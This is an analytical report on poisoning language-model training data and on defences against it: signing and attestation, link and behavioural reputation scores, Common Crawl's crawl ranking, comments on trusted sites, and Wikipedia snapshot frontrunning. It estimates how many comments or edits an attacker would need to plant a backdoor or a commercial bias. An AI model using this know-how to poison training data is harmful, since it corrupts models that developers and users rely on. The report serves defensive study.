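Some attackers create many identities. Keys and self-issued identifiers are free, and domains are cheap. A publisher's certificate costs more, but it can sign any number of articles. A $1,000 certificate would add $4 per document if it signed all 250 poison documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An attacker therefore needs many identities only to make the documents look unrelated or to get around per-account posting limits.

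Personhood credentials are meant to stop this, and on a single forum they should. They are much weaker across the web, because a person's accounts on different sites can't be linked. This protects Moss's privacy, but it also means an attacker could open one account on each of 250 forums and look like 250 different people to a developer who crawled them all.

A limit on posts per person would slow this attacker down. Placing 250 documents through comments takes about 190,000 attempts, going by Graf and colleagues' estimate. If each of the 250 forums allowed a person ten posts a month, the attacker could make 2,500 attempts a month and would need more than six years.

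An attacker can speed this up by renting real identities. With ten people's credentials, the same campaign would take under eight months and, at $100 per person per month (an invented price), cost about $7,600. The credentials would be genuine, and their owners would have no reason to report anything.

Using a stolen identity is riskier for the attacker, because the owner may notice and have the key or account blocked. Until then, the thief benefits from whatever trust the owner has earned. A thief who takes over Moss's social media accounts might also get a platform to sign identity assertions in Moss's name.

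None of these mechanisms stops an attacker who signs under a true name. A company that wanted models to favour its slug pellets could publish hundreds of slanted articles on its own site, each correctly attributed through a valid certificate and a real employee's signature.

A long record under one name can mislead people too. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a widely used compression tool, and became one of its maintainers. In early 2024 Jia Tan signed two releases that contained a backdoor. The signatures were valid and correctly showed that the releases came from a maintainer. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

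### When someone finds the poison after training

Suppose an investigator traces a model's backdoor to an article with the club's identity assertion. The developer still has to retrain or correct the model, but the attestation gives them someone to question about who had access to the key. The developer can also exclude the club from later crawls and warn other companies about it. A name is more useful for this than a key, because the club's next key will come with a certificate in the same name.

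The prospect of exposure may also deter some attackers. Someone who signs a poison document has an expected loss of q × L, where q is the chance that the poison is found and traced to them, and L is what they would then lose. L is roughly the price of a new identity if the signer used a throwaway one, while a newspaper could lose its readers' trust and perhaps face the cost of a lawsuit. An attacker in a country that won't prosecute may lose very little even after signing with their real name. For any of these signers, q could be small, because backdoors and poison documents are both hard to detect.

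The accused can also claim that someone stole the key. If Moss reports that his key was stolen on 1 June, trusted timestamps can show which texts existed before that date, and a developer can keep those. Without timestamps, the developer must either discard Moss's honest posts or keep the thief's. These checks all require the developer to have saved the signatures, timestamps and identity results during the crawl.

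Personhood credentials allow limited accountability without a name. The forum can block Moss's pseudonym, and he can't get another pseudonym there with a credential from the same issuer. But the forum can't tell other sites which of their users to block.

### Writers who can't sign, or shouldn't have to

Requiring attestation would exclude almost all existing web text, and many authors have died or can't be found to sign it now. A domain's current owner could sign its old pages, but this would prove only that the owner endorses them today.

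Many writers have good reason to stay anonymous. People use pseudonyms to describe an illness, a violent partner or an employer's misconduct, and a corpus of signed text would contain little of this writing. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment*, the coalition's review of possible harms, warns that higher prices for content with credentials could shut out marginalised communities and smaller media outlets that lack the tools or can't always use them safely. A developer who favoured signed text would create a similar disadvantage. Yet IPTC hopes that a missing credential alone will one day suggest that content might not be trustworthy.

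Signing can also expose people. The human rights group WITNESS examines this danger through seven scenarios in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report it launched in July 2026. *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), WITNESS's account of the launch, says that about thirty experts reviewed the report, and lists its three pathways to harm: regulatory misuse, architectural capture and implementation failures.

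Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* reproduces parts of several scenarios. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name. By default, the software uses a CAWG identity assertion to attach her account details to every file she exports. Months later, she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, with her name still in the file.

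In another example, a human rights organisation keeps its identity out of footage from a conflict zone. But the footage carries the signature of the software that made it, and the organisation uses the same software for videos it publishes under its own name. Few others in the region use that software, so a hostile government can work out who made the footage.

The report also considers laws that require identification. A government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials, and C2PA's specification already allows this. Checking a credential could also put readers at risk, because it may send their IP address to an outside server. Mondaq mentions a scenario in which someone is refused a role for having verified content that the government disliked.

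These stories are invented and mostly concern pictures and video, and WITNESS supports provenance technology in principle. But the filmmaker's problem could arise from a default setting alone, and text would be easier to search than video. If a published corpus included a column of signers' names, anyone could look up everything a person had signed, including pages they had since deleted. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping the column private. The risk to readers matters less here, because a developer who checks millions of pages reveals little about any one person's interests.

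### What selective disclosure can hide

The usual reply is that a writer can prove one fact without revealing the rest. Moss could show that a member of the horticultural society signed an article without showing which member. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways to protect a signer's identity:

- The signer can create a certificate under a pseudonym. This hides the real name but links everything signed with that certificate, and no outsider vouches for the signer.
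- The signer can use a new certificate for each file, as Google's Pixel 10 does. Readers can't link the files, but the issuer can recognise every certificate.
- With BBS signatures, an issuer signs a set of facts about a person, who can later prove some of them without showing the rest. Neither readers nor the issuer can link the proofs.
- A zero-knowledge proof can replace an ordinary signature after signing. It shows that a valid certificate from a trusted authority signed the file, without revealing which certificate.

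Paquin has built prototypes of the last two. C2PA's current specification doesn't support BBS signatures, and existing validators can't process the zero-knowledge version. Adding a private credential through an identity assertion doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the file still contains the software's ordinary certificate, which is linkable.

CAWG is considering a different approach, which Perry and Scouten call an identity hook, for a future version. The software would create a new key for each work and keep a private record of which key belongs to which work. Moss could later prove that he made one article without revealing that he made any other.

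A publisher can also remove a name before release. The Creator Assertions Working Group gives the example of a human rights organisation that deletes a witness's identity from her footage. But the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* quotes C2PA's warning that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases.

Even perfect cryptography can only prevent the signature from revealing the author. If a horticultural society has six members and one of them writes about slugs, proof of membership nearly identifies the author. The subject or style of the text may also reveal who wrote it.

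Strong anonymity also removes much of the accountability that attestation is meant to add. If nobody can link two signatures, a developer who finds one of a signer's 250 poison documents can't use its signature to find the rest. The issuer can't help either, because the system prevents it from recognising its own credentials. A stable pseudonym would let the developer remove everything by the same signer without learning a name, but it would also let anyone else collect those texts and search them for clues to the author's identity.

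## Reputation scores from links, past behaviour and human ratings

A reputation score turns evidence about a source into a number, even if the source never signs anything. For the gardening club, that evidence might include links from other sites, security companies' records from years of watching its domain, and a reviewer's assessment of its articles. Scoring doesn't require the writer's cooperation, so it can cover old and anonymous pages that nobody will ever attest to. But a score nearly always applies to a registered domain or host, not to a page or person.

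### PageRank and harmonic centrality

The simplest link score counts how many sites link to a given site. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, point out that this count is easy to inflate, because anyone can create more sites and link from them. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for their search engine, gives more weight to links from important sites. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the PageRank of a site p as

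r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N.

The sum runs over every site q that links to p. ω(q) is the number of sites that q links to, N is the number of sites on the web, and α is usually 0.85. With that value, each site passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the sites it links to, and every site also receives the same small fixed amount. Software starts from equal scores and repeats the calculation until the ranking is stable.

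Harmonic centrality uses distances instead. Boldi and Vigna define it as

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

The direction matters because anyone could raise their own score by linking to famous sites if distance were measured outwards from the scored site. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the distance in that direction, but this is probably a notation error, since the page refers readers to Boldi and Vigna for details.

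### One good link against ten thousand bad ones

Suppose the web has a million sites, each two links away from a hub, such as a big gardening portal. The hub's harmonic centrality is 1,000,000 × ½, or 500,000, ignoring the few closer sites that connect the others to it, which barely change the sum. Now the hub links to a new site. The hub is one link from the new site and all the others are three links away, so that single link gives the new site a score of 1,000,000 × ⅓ + 1, or about 333,334, which is two thirds of the hub's score.

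The same link counts very differently in PageRank, which divides the hub's score among the sites it links to. If the hub has 2,000 times the average PageRank and links to 10,000 sites, each site receives 0.85 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.17 times the average.

The results are reversed for a link farm, a group of sites that someone creates to link to a target. If 10,000 farm sites have no incoming links, each has the fixed PageRank of 0.15 times the average. Each passes 85% of that to the target, which adds up to 1,275 times the average. In harmonic centrality, each farm site adds just 1 to the target's score.

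| Site | PageRank (average = 1) | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| The hub | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| New site with no incoming links | 0.15 | 0 |
| New site with one link from the hub | 0.32 | 333,334 |
| New site with links from 10,000 farm sites | 1,275 | 10,000 |

Common Crawl says that harmonic centrality is harder to game than PageRank. The example supports this for link farms, but not for bought links. At $10 to $15 a year for each domain, the farm would cost at least $100,000 a year and produce a far lower harmonic score than one link from the hub. A sponsored article on the portal would surely be cheaper. The buyer wouldn't need many such links, because a second one from an equally central site would hardly shorten any distances and so would add almost nothing to the score.

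One of the axioms Boldi and Vigna propose requires that an extra incoming link always raise a site's score. This requirement is sensible for describing a network, but the higher score is also what people pay for when they buy links.

However, a site with two thirds of the hub's score may still rank far below it. Distances in large networks are short and don't vary much. Boldi and Vigna cite an average of 4.74 steps between Facebook users. If the same is true of the web, millions of sites have similar harmonic scores, and a small difference in score can mean a large difference in rank.

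### TrustRank and the hand-picked seeds

TrustRank starts from sites that a person has checked, called seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues assumed that good sites seldom link to bad ones, so a site that good sites link to is probably good too. Their formula is the same as PageRank's, except that the fixed amount of score PageRank gives to every site goes only to the seeds. Each site then passes on 85% of its trust, divided among the sites it links to.

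They tested it on the AltaVista search engine's index from August 2003, which grouped several billion pages into about 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, they first ranked sites by how well their outgoing links led to the rest of the web. Many of the top sites were spam, because spammers had copied an entire popular web directory to look like helpful collections of links. The team took the top 25,000 sites, dropped those that no major directory listed, and examined 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand. They kept 178 sites, each of which belonged to an identifiable authority, such as a university, government body or company, and was therefore less likely to deteriorate soon.

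To measure the results, the team sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each with 5% of the total PageRank, and sampled 50 sites from each. The first bucket contained 86 sites and the last contained 5 million. Of the 1,000 sampled sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the second PageRank bucket and half of the ninth and tenth. When the team sorted sites by TrustRank into buckets of the same sizes, the top five contained virtually no spam.

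TrustRank can pick out a small group of very clean sites, but it sorts the rest poorly. Keeping only the top ten TrustRank buckets would have raised the share of good sites in the sample from 82% to 86%, while removing 45% of the good ones. TrustRank couldn't sort 13.2 million sites, 43% of the total, because they had no incoming links and scored zero.

The judgements also came from one of the researchers, who learned to recognise spam by watching search engine staff at work. The judgements concerned attempts to deceive search engines, not false statements, so a tidy company site full of slanted articles about slug pellets would probably have counted as good.

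An attacker can try to get a link from a site near a seed. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers who posted links on unmoderated message boards, and others who built a "honey pot", a useful resource with hidden links to spam, so that honest sites would link to it.

### How Common Crawl decides what to fetch

Link scores influence training data because Common Crawl uses one to decide which pages to collect. According to *Common Crawl*, a set of slides by one of its engineers (Nagel, 2023), a monthly crawl captures about 3 billion pages, which link to more than 25 billion different addresses. The organisation calculated PageRank until 2012, then relied mainly on rankings donated by the search engine blekko, and switched to harmonic centrality in 2017. Common Crawl (2017) described the new ranking as having "less influence from spam" when it released its first in-house graph of links.

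The process works roughly as follows:

1. Common Crawl builds a graph of the links between domains from three monthly crawls and ranks the domains by harmonic centrality.
2. It gives each domain a budget, the largest number of addresses the crawler may take from it. In 2022, the top domains had a budget of 35 million. Domains ranked below 64 million, or never seen before, had 1,000. The rest fell in between on a logarithmic scale.
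3. Within each domain, it scores pages by their links and adds a random amount, so that obscure pages have some chance.
4. It uses these ranks for the next three crawls and then builds a new graph.

Answering a question from Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel confirmed that the approach was still the same apart from small adjustments.

These budgets do little to stop a small attack. An unknown domain could supply up to 1,000 pages, four times the 250 poison documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A low rank is a bigger obstacle because the crawler may never visit the domain. In early 2023, the crawler had 45 million domains on its list and fetched pages from 35 million of them. Recent graphs contain between 94 and 163 million domains. The crawler always looks for new addresses in the sitemaps or home pages of top-ranked domains, but only sometimes does so for lower-ranked ones.

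*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, fitted a statistical model to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025. In the best fit, about 40% of the domains formed a stable core that appeared in every crawl, while the others came and went. The core is a feature of the model, not a list of actual domains, and the fit had a visible error for the changing part. If the model is roughly right, an attacker with a page on a core domain can count on the crawler returning, while the owner of an obscure domain may have to wait.

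Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in the corpus, because the crawler follows site owners' rules and tries not to overload their servers. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). Repeated captures of the same text add little once a developer has removed duplicates, so a high rank mainly allows more distinct pages from a domain to be included.

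### What a high rank means

Common Crawl's graph includes every kind of link, even those that load fonts, images and program code. A domain can therefore rank highly because thousands of sites use its fonts, even if nobody has read its text.

There is also little evidence that the ranking picks good sites. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a discussion begun by Behrendt (2022), Nagel said he couldn't tell whether Common Crawl's ranks were better or worse than other public rankings. The others listed only their top million sites, too few to guide the crawler. Yu and colleagues found that the number of links to a page correlates poorly with the score a classifier gives it as training data.

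The switch to harmonic centrality didn't keep spam out either. In October 2017, the crawler collected 56 million pages, about 1.5% of that month's crawl, from 70,000 domains in a cluster of linked spam sites. Those pages linked to 320,000 domains with 2.5 billion subdomains. Common Crawl then limited how many subdomains it would visit per domain and began looking for the worst clusters.

One of Nagel's tests looks for spam by multiplying a domain's rank by its number of known subdomains. In a 2021 graph, a spam domain ranked about 34 millionth had almost a million subdomains. Blogspot.com had over 5 million, but it ranked 24th, so its product was about 270,000 times smaller. Once the test finds a few spam domains, the links between them lead to the rest of the cluster. The test would miss a poisoner with 250 articles on one domain, because it relies on spam being spread across many subdomains.

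### Search marketers and the crawl ranking

Marketers who used to work on Google rankings now pay attention to Common Crawl's rankings. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026), a January post on Common Crawl's own blog, describes the trend. Metehan Yesilyurt, a search consultant, has built a free tool that shows the ranks of about 18 million domains at five points between 2023 and 2025. Marketers use such data to compare themselves with competitors, judge which sites to seek links from, and check whether new links have improved their position.

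Burns, who works for Common Crawl, writes that one link from a site deep in the web's core could help more than dozens from isolated sites. The hub example shows the same effect. In March 2026, Common Crawl added its own lookup tool, which plots the scores of the top 1,000 domains over time.

These marketers hope that more crawling will lead chatbots to mention their clients more often, but this is unproven. Language models often cite the domains at the top of the ranking, but Burns thinks the main reason is probably that those domains really are authoritative. Chatbots also search the live web, where a site's position in ordinary search results matters.

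A poisoner only needs to get pages into the crawl, whether or not the marketers are right about chatbots, and can use the same published ranks to check whether a purchased link worked. The incentive to buy links could grow if developers also used these scores to choose training data. *Pretraining Data Selection via Web Graph Centrality* proposes doing so with a method that varies the mix of central and peripheral hosts.

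### Scores from a domain's behaviour

Security companies score domains by their behaviour. When someone visits example.org, their computer first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Networks can record the results, and over time the records show which addresses a domain has used and which other domains have shared them.

Notos, which Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues (2010) presented in *Building a Dynamic Reputation System for DNS*, learns from such records. It uses three kinds of evidence:

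- where the domain's addresses are, how many it has had, and which networks they belong to
- what the other domains at those addresses are called
- whether known malware has contacted the domain or its addresses.

Notos scores a new domain by comparing it with known good and bad ones. On traffic from 1.4 million users of an internet provider, it detected 96.8% of malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.38% of legitimate ones. It identified some of the malicious domains weeks or months before public blocklists did.

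*PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) scores a domain on the day someone registers it, whereas Notos has to wait until people look the domain up. The method is based on the premise that spammers need many domains and buy them in unusual ways, for example in sudden batches with similar names. It uses the name itself, any earlier registration of it, and the other names registered at about the same time. On five months of .com and .net registrations, it caught 70% of the domains later used for abuse, with a false-positive rate of 0.35%.

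At Notos's error rate, a developer would lose about 133,000 honest domains from the 35 million that Common Crawl reached in early 2023. That loss might hardly harm a model, but the system would probably also miss the poisoner, which is a greater problem.

Both systems learned from domains known for spam, malware and similar abuse, so they detect the habits of people who run those schemes. Neither uses the text of a page in its score. Unlike a spammer, a poisoner doesn't need to keep changing domains. One who kept the same name for years on ordinary hosting would have DNS records like those of any small business.

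Behavioural scores can still limit how an attacker spreads documents across domains. Registering 250 similar domain names in one afternoon would produce the pattern that PREDATOR is designed to detect. An attacker could avoid this by registering dissimilar names slowly, or by putting all the documents on one domain. Using one domain is cheaper but makes the documents easier to remove together.

### Ratings by people who read the news

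Human raters can judge what a site publishes, which links and DNS records don't show. The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, corrects its errors, and says who owns it. Other organisations rely on volunteers, panels of readers or lists compiled by fact-checkers to rate news sites.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated strongly, even though some raters judge accuracy and others also consider political bias. To combine the sets into a single scale, they used the existing ratings to estimate scores for domains a rater had not covered, then used a statistical method to extract what the raters had in common.

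The combined list covers 11,520 domains. Common Crawl reached about 3,000 times as many in one month of early 2023. Counting domains makes the list's coverage look worse than it is, because big news sites have many pages, but the list doesn't cover gardening forums, shops or personal sites.

Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because they may have read the same fact-checks or applied the same professional standards, and so could share the same mistakes. The correlation measures how similarly they rank whole domains, so two raters can agree that a newspaper is good without having seen the sponsored article in its travel section.

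### Extending the ratings to the rest of the web

People can't read 35 million sites, so researchers have tried to predict the ratings people would give them. For *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) used Common Crawl data from December 2024 to build a graph of 45 million domains and about a billion links. They trained models on domains that already had ratings, using the links around each domain and the text of its pages, and found that both helped to predict credibility.

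Researchers usually test such a model by hiding some of the known ratings and checking whether it can recover them. This measures how well the model works on sites like those people chose to rate, which are mostly news sites. It provides little evidence about how well the model works on sites such as hobby forums, which have no known ratings to compare with. An attacker can also manipulate the model's inputs by buying links to a new site and filling it with text in the style of a respected newspaper.

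A developer could instead ask a language model how credible a site is. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) tests this with nine models. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another, but only 0.50 with those of human experts. The models may agree more with each other than with the experts because they learned the same things from the same web pages.

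Larger models more often declined to rate a site because they lacked information, while smaller ones more often invented an answer. Declining is the better response, but it leaves obscure sites without a rating. Using a language model to vet training data is also circular, because the model may have learned a site's reputation partly from web pages that an attacker wrote to praise it.

### Judging new text by an old record

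All of these scores use a domain's past to judge what it publishes now. If the gardening club's domain passes to a new owner, the old links still raise its rank, its DNS history contains no malware, and any rating stands until someone reviews the site again. The buyer of an established domain can therefore acquire good scores of every kind with it. A hacked site keeps its scores in the same way. Updating the scores frequently helps, but they still lag behind changes to the site. Links may stay up for years, and DNS records might never show that the articles have become dishonest.

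A new or obscure site has the opposite problem. It may be excellent, but few people link to it, networks seldom see a request for it, and nobody has rated it, so the developer has to choose a default score. A low default excludes good obscure sites along with attackers' sites, while a high default lets an attacker in with a new domain, without earning or buying a reputation. In their simplest baseline, Gyöngyi and colleagues gave unchecked sites a score of ½, which marks them as unknown but leaves open how to treat them. Since most domains are obscure, the default may affect more of them than the measured scores do.

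People also try to manipulate any score once they know it matters. By 2003, spammers were already copying directories to exploit link-based rankings. A publisher who wants a better human rating can add an ownership page and a corrections policy without changing the articles. Tests often leave out this kind of manipulation. For example, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, used a PageRank-style score to protect a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, but assumed the attacker didn't know about the score.

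Keeping a score secret would make it harder to manipulate, because attackers couldn't easily tell whether their changes had raised it. But then honest site owners couldn't find out why a developer had excluded them, and outside researchers couldn't check the score for errors or bias.

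## Trusted sites that publish strangers' text

A domain's reputation score reflects what its operator has done over the years, but the domain may also contain user-contributed text, which is text written by someone other than the operator. For example, a reply in a gardening club's forum may come from someone who opened an account that morning. A developer who scores whole domains would trust that reply as much as the club's own articles.

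A domain's score can be accurate for the site as a whole but misleading about individual posts. Suppose a forum has a million posts, ten of them hostile. A rater who reads 300 posts at random will almost certainly see none of the hostile ones and will rightly call the forum good. But hostile posts aren't necessarily rarer on sites with good scores, because attackers choose where to post and may prefer those sites. Blogspot.com, for example, ranked near the top of Common Crawl's domain graph, although Google, which operates it, wrote almost none of its blogs.

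### Ways onto someone else's site

The routes differ mainly in how much the operator knows about the text. Operators invite comments and forum posts from anyone and often read them only after they appear, if at all. A blog may keep accepting comments for years after its owner has lost interest.

Wikis let visitors change the main text. They keep a public history of every edit, and volunteers on a busy wiki undo most vandalism quickly. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub publish millions of projects under one domain without reading them, so a developer can learn almost nothing about a particular project from the domain's score.

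Some sites sell space for guest articles, which may look just like the site's own articles. The operator has at least agreed to publish the text, but has a financial reason not to check it carefully. Google treats paying for posts that contain links as link spam. A poisoner needs only the text, so a guest article without links would fall outside that rule.

On a compromised site, a stranger's text appears without the operator's knowledge. An intruder can add pages, alter old ones, or show extra text only to crawlers. The domain keeps its age, links and certificate, and software that signs every page automatically would sign the intruder's pages too. An operator who discovers the break-in can clean up the site, but not the copies crawlers have already made.

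Advertising doesn't seem to give strangers another way to get their text into crawled data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements in the HTML that Common Crawl stores, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three quarters of the slots contained a separate embedded document that text extraction doesn't reach, and none of the text they found in the other slots came from an advertiser.

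### Google's policy on borrowed reputation

Search engines have the same problem with outsiders' text. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines site reputation abuse as publishing third-party pages on a site to exploit the site's ranking signals. A typical example is a coupon section that an outside company runs on a newspaper's site. Google counts users and freelancers as third parties, but their text breaks the policy only if someone publishes it for that purpose. According to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Site Reputation Abuse Policy with Clarified Guidelines*, a secondary summary, platforms for user-generated content remain acceptable. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported in November 2024 that Google had enforced the policy since May, and only by having staff review individual sites.

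Like Google's policy on expired domains, this one affects search rankings, not crawling, and depends on the publisher's purpose. But Google also describes systems that detect when one section of a site differs sharply from the rest and then rank that section as if it were a separate site. A developer could likewise score the club's sponsored section separately from its articles. This wouldn't catch a comment below an article or a guest article filed among the club's own.

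Publishers objected to the policy, and in November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large technology platforms. Reuters' *Google offers changes to Search spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) says the Commission found that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners, which the Commission considers a common and legitimate way to earn money. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Google stopped applying manual spam demotions for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein on 30 August 2026. The policy is unchanged elsewhere (medianet, *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission*, 2026). A developer who excluded every site with partner content would also lose a lot of ordinary journalism.

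### The chance that a comment reaches a training set

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on someone else's page would end up in a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in their own copies of those pages with a question and answer averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the text extractor and filters used for Dolma 3.

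| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.44% |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages, so the overall figure is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, a difference too large to come from rounding.

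Pages with their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, at 7.2%. The team also had a language model rewrite the inserted comments over several rounds to help the pages pass, but the pass rate hardly rose. A plausible reason is that the filters evaluate the whole page, and the commenter writes only a few dozen words of it.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But 0.13% is an upper limit that an attacker would reach only by commenting on every page that has comments, or about 100 million pages in a monthly crawl of 3 billion. The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering and 0.067% is a share of the finished pool. Filters remove most pages, so the affected pages would make up more than 0.13% of what is left.

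### How many comments an attacker would need

The earlier estimate of about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents assumes that the attacker picks pages at random from the crawl. But 96.6% of those pages have no comments, and an attacker can skip them. On pages with comments, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 successes would take about 6,300 comments. One person with a personhood credential, making the 2,500 posts a month assumed earlier, would need less than three months instead of more than six years.

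Several things could raise the number again. The study started from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, while an attacker has to guess which pages the crawler will visit after the comment appears. If the crawler visited one in five of those pages in time, the attacker would need about 32,000 comments.

Moderation would also remove some comments. To avoid harming users of real websites, the team tested posting only on their own local copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software. They set these copies to accept anonymous comments. Finding old comments in a page's HTML doesn't show that the page still accepts new ones or that its spam filter would let them through.

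According to an appendix to the study, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accept comments without an account. These figures can't come from the main sample, which had only half as many pages in total. If the 23% applies more widely, most comment sections require at least an account, which slows attackers but doesn't stop them.

Comment length could matter even more. Souly and colleagues' poison documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a 37-word comment has about 50. If the attack depends on the amount of poison text rather than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus to match their 420,000 tokens, and would have to post about 210,000 to get that many in. Graf and colleagues didn't train a model on comments containing a backdoor trigger, so we can't tell from their study whether an attacker would need to post closer to 6,300 comments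 or 210,000.

The estimate also comes from a single set of filters, and other developers process pages differently. Some use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the team tried this with GPT-4o-mini, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Random characters, like those in Souly and colleagues' poison, survived in 1.2% of 257. In a test with harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, though 70% kept the harmful content. Rewriting would therefore stop most attacks that depend on an exact string, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to spread an opinion.

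### What the poison text did to models

To measure the effect, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. They mixed in question-and-answer texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. These texts made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The team then tuned the models on clean chat and safety data.

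They tested each model on questions it hadn't seen. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A neutral model would prefer the attacker's company about half the time. The table shows the increase in how often each model preferred the attacker's company, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

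| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest dose, the poison shifted every untuned model by about 20 points. Tuning removed most of that shift, especially in the larger models. The two or three points left in the largest models could be noise, since each pair of companies had just 20 test questions.

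The poison's effect also depended on its format. The results in the table are for text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. A version without speaker labels, which looks more like an ordinary comment, moved the untuned 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points, but the effect disappeared after tuning.

Even the lowest dose would require an unusually large comment campaign. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. If 4% of posted comments reached the corpus, an attacker would have to post about 260,000. The study shows that comments can reach a training set and that text of this kind can bias an untuned model, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting bias in a tuned one.

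The risk may be greater in languages with less text on the web. Graf and colleagues note that the same number of comments makes up a larger share of a smaller corpus. Developers who need every page they can find may also filter less strictly.

### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia has better moderation than most sites, but training sets usually contain a snapshot of it. If someone makes a malicious edit just before the snapshot, the edit stays in the snapshot even if volunteers undo it on the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

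Researchers who studied English Wikipedia in 2022 found that it published snapshots of its articles twice a month. The software copied articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, so an outsider could predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before it was copied, leaving volunteers little time to undo the change. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot with the best timing.

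In the other languages studied, the share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict.

Carlini and colleagues don't expect anyone to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, because the site limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. But at a 6.5% success rate, an attacker who wanted 250 altered documents would need only about 3,800 edits. If the developer uses only one snapshot, the attacker would have to time all the edits for that snapshot, since the next one won't contain edits that volunteers have undone. That many edits in a day could easily attract attention.

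One of the two defences the team proposed is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when an article will be copied. If a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average and the copying takes 24 hours, about 90% of bad edits would miss the snapshot. The remaining 10% is more than the 6.5% estimated for the attack itself, but comparing the two figures doesn't show how much random order would help, because the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate and the calculations are based on different assumptions.

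The other defence is the delay mentioned earlier, in which the curator waits and then applies any corrections that trusted editors have made. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many. However, these percentages cover only edits that somebody eventually undid. They exclude false sentences that nobody noticed, which a longer delay might not remove. The delay would also help less for articles with little activity and languages with few moderators.

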